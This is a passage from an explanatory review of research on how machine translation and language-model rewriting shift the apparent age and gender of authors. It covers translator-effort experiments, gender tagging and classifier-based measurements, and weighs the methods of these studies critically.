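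It argues that such a loss is harmful because it can hurt the self-esteem of the people concerned and influence everyone else who reads the translations. If translated text mostly carries the style of a dominant group, readers may come to think of that style as the most correct or prestigious. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has tested them for the shift that Hovy and colleagues reported. A reader learns little about an author from a single review, so any effect on readers would probably have to build up over many translations.

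Savoldi and colleagues also criticise the study for not examining which wordings the systems overproduce, or which features of style mark each group. This is a serious gap, because a developer who knows only that the translations sound 65% male doesn't know what to change.

The type of classifier used in 2020 would make the gap fairly easy to fill. Logistic regression adds up weighted character sequences, so the difference in average score between two English versions of the same reviews splits exactly into one term per sequence:

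difference = Σ wᵢ × (mean of xᵢ in version 2 − mean of xᵢ in version 1)

The largest terms would show which sequences made the second version look more male or more female. The group's English paraphrases would suit this analysis because both versions are in English. The result would explain only the classifier's behaviour, not how human readers react.

Bianchi, Fornaciari and Hovy returned to the subject of harm in *Gender and Age Bias in Commercial Machine Translation*, a 2023 chapter written with Debora Nozza. According to its abstract, the bias can cause misunderstandings about a writer's unspoken assumptions and goals, which normally differ between demographic groups. For example, a reader might mistake a 20-year-old's joke for a 55-year-old's complaint.

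The four also computed fairness scores for the different groups and explored whether the bias could help correct a skewed sample. Presumably the idea is that if a sample sounds too young and too female, translation could bring its apparent makeup closer to that of the population. That would only change how the writers sound, though, and the sample would still contain the same people's opinions.

### The cost of correcting grammatical gender

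In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) directly measured the burden that errors of grammatical gender place on people. They had 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. The sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks, and each contained at least one word whose translation depends on a person's gender, such as "friend", which is *amigo* or *amiga* in Spanish.

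Different participants made the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence. The researchers timed the work and counted the edits. The table shows averages over six tests, which differed in language, type of text or type of participant.

| Per 250 sentences | Feminine version | Masculine version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min |
| Edits per 100 words | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| Sentences that needed changes | 221 | 64 |

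The feminine versions took about twice as long to correct and needed about three times as many edits. The difference was smallest when the English sentence contained a clue such as *she* or *he*, but even then the feminine versions took 36% longer. When professionals corrected German translations of English sentences that left the gender open, the feminine versions took more than four times as long.

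Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a customer would pay, at market rates, to have the Italian translations of about 5,600 English words corrected. If the price depends on the amount of editing, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30, a difference of 14%. This figure is sensitive to the price scheme, which charges a higher rate above 10 edits per 100 words, because the feminine versions averaged 10.9. If the price depends only on the length of the text, both versions cost €177.30 and the translator isn't paid for the extra work.

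By the 2021 survey's definitions, this is an allocational harm, because women get a worse service from the same tool. The error is grammatical, so anyone who knows Spanish can see that *amigo* is wrong for a woman and replace it. A review that sounds male only in style contains no wrong word, so its author would not know what to correct, and may never see the translation at all. Nobody has measured whether this harms the author, or how much.

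The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with automatic measures. Savoldi and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = −0.19) between the number of extra edits a sentence needed and the gap between its feminine and masculine versions in BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one. The 2020 study also relies on an automatic measure, KL divergence, and there is no evidence on whether a larger divergence means more harm to anyone.

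Few researchers have involved the people affected. Savoldi and colleagues searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found 105 on gender in machine translation. Only 24 used human participants to assess bias, and in 18 of those the participants judged the output instead of describing their own experience as users.

### Gender tags and the risk of stereotyping

One remedy is to tell the translation system the speaker's gender. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2018) put the word "FEMALE" or "MALE" in front of every English sentence, both in training and in use, so that the system could learn which translations go with each tag. Using European Parliament speeches, they trained systems with and without tags to translate from English into ten languages.

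The tags raised the BLEU score significantly for French (from 37.8 to 39.3), Italian and Danish, and lowered it significantly for Finnish. The other six languages showed no significant change. In French sentences where the speaker used "I", the score rose by 1.25 points for women and 0.66 for men. Women's sentences had scored lower without the tags, so the gap between women and men shrank from 1.7 points to 1.1.

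The speeches are also somewhat relevant to the idea that training data explains the shift. In the English–French part, men spoke 67% of the sentences, and speakers aged 50 to 60 accounted for 44%. Hovy and colleagues' classifiers predicted a similar author profile too often. The figures show that a public collection of translated text can be heavily skewed towards older men, but not that Google, Microsoft or DeepL relied on this one.

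Tags have practical drawbacks. A tagged system, like Rabinovich and colleagues' gender-aware systems, needs the author's gender. Someone who pastes another person's review into a translation website may not know it, and the author may not want to reveal it. Savoldi and colleagues advise against guessing gender from first names, because a wrong guess introduces another bias. They also report that a tag can make a system more likely to translate everyone mentioned in a sentence as the same gender.

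A translation system can avoid the need for personal data by offering a feminine and a masculine translation and letting the user choose. Google Translate was already doing this for some short, ambiguous phrases when the 2021 survey appeared. This works for a choice between *amigo* and *amiga*, but a writing style doesn't have two standard versions to choose from.

Balancing the training data may not be enough either. The survey cites evidence that forms that are rare in a translation system's training data become even rarer in its output, so part of the skew can come from the system's design.

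A more basic objection is that a system which makes women "sound female" may be imposing a stereotype. Vanmassenhove and colleagues noticed that their tags changed word choice as well as grammar. They compare the French verb *crois* ("believe") with *pense* ("think"), which expresses less confidence. In the speeches, *crois* was the 303rd most frequent word among men and the 373rd among women, while *pense* ranked about the same for both. A system that learns this modest difference between group averages could make a confident woman sound less sure of herself.

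Vanmassenhove's doctoral thesis, *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020), acknowledges the problem and says that less assertive wording for women is not necessarily desirable. Savoldi and colleagues also warn that differences between men's and women's language are easy to oversimplify and far from universal.

The objection applies to the 2020 test as well. A translation system could reach a KL divergence of zero by adding stereotypically female words to women's reviews until the classifier labelled half the sample as women. It would then pass the test while representing the individual authors worse than before. The predicted split doesn't show whether a system has preserved each author's own style or matched the average style of the author's gender.

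Researchers in Milan have since turned to pronouns. *What about em?* (2023) examines how commercial systems fail to handle some of them, including newly coined ones. In *A Tale of Pronouns* (2023), Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Lauscher used methods for inspecting a model's inner workings to reduce gender bias in translations by instruction-tuned language models. Both papers address how a translation refers to people, not how old or male its author sounds.

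### Text rewritten by language models

The largest later test of whether a machine changes an author's apparent age and gender involved rewriting within English. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite texts by authors with known traits. They gave the models neutral instructions, such as "rephrase the text" or "improve its grammar", and the meaning mostly stayed close to the original.

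For age and gender, they used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, with up to about 4,000 words from each member. The sample was balanced by gender, party and age group (27–40, 41–55, 56–70 and over 70). They trained several types of classifier on the original speeches and applied them to the rewritten ones. As in the Milan group's 2021 paraphrase test, the language and the classifier stayed the same.

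| Macro-F1 | Original | Rewritten | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (two groups) | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Age (four groups) | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |

Both drops are statistically significant. The classifiers also changed their predictions more often from female to male than the reverse (d = 0.37), and more often from younger to older (d = 1.09). Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewritten texts tend to resemble the writing of older, male and politically liberal authors.

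Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. The researchers trained and tested a classifier hundreds of times on different splits of the same speeches, and the averages here are of the number of predictions that changed in each direction per run. A d of 1.09 means that changes towards "older" outnumbered changes towards "younger" by a wide margin relative to the variation between runs. It does not mean that the speakers sounded a standard deviation older, and it does not measure how many years older they sounded.

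The result for age is also weaker than its large d suggests. The age classifiers scored 0.107 above chance on the original speeches and 0.016 above chance on the rewritten ones, a loss of about 85% of their advantage. Sourati and colleagues write that the classifiers still perform "well above chance", which is true for gender but not for age.

When a classifier can barely distinguish a 35-year-old from a 75-year-old, its "older" label is weak evidence about how either of them sounds. The rewriting may have given everyone the same middle-aged or elderly style, which would also lower the score to chance. Or the classifiers may have defaulted to an older group when the text no longer resembled their training data. Their predictions became more concentrated in one age group after rewriting, so they weren't guessing at random, but either explanation would account for this concentration.

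The researchers' counting method could add to the effect. The percentages they plot include only speeches that the classifier had labelled correctly before the rewriting. If the classifier had recognised young speakers more reliably than old ones, even random changes would make more labels older than younger, because the youngest group can only be relabelled as older.

The gender result is more solid, because the classifiers kept about 64% of their advantage over chance. But as in the 2021 paraphrase test, a classifier trained on people's own words may misjudge machine-written ones. The speeches also run from the 1870s to the 2010s, and no women sat in Congress before 1917. Sourati and colleagues do not mention balancing the sample by period, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell older English from newer English. It isn't clear how that would bias the result.

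Sourati and colleagues examined wording, which the 2020 study had not. Across their collections of texts, rewriting reduced pronouns, swear words and conversational words such as "yeah" and "um". This fits the direction of the shift. Johannsen and colleagues had found that women use more pronouns in reviews, and the human raters in Flekova and colleagues' study took short colloquial words as a sign of youth. But Sourati and colleagues did not test whether the loss of these words changed the predictions.

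Rewriting also removed some markers of gender. In the original speeches, women used more negative-emotion words and more social words than men. After rewriting, the difference in negative-emotion words was no longer significant, while the difference in social words remained.

Sourati and colleagues point out that losing such markers may reduce the risk of surveillance and discrimination, and a reviewer may well prefer that a company can't work out their age or gender. But rewriting is unreliable protection, because the classifiers could still guess gender better than chance. If the default style really is that of an older man, rewriting also hides people unequally, since a young woman loses more of her own voice than an older man does.

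These results may not hold for translation. Rewriting an English speech is a different task from translating a German review, and the three language models, which date from 2022 to 2024, are several generations old. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 test on the translation systems of 2025 or 2026. Current research on gender in translation still concentrates on grammar. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *A Framework for Annotating Gender in Machine Translation*, call gender bias a central challenge, including for language models, and illustrate it with the translation of "I am a nurse" into Italian.
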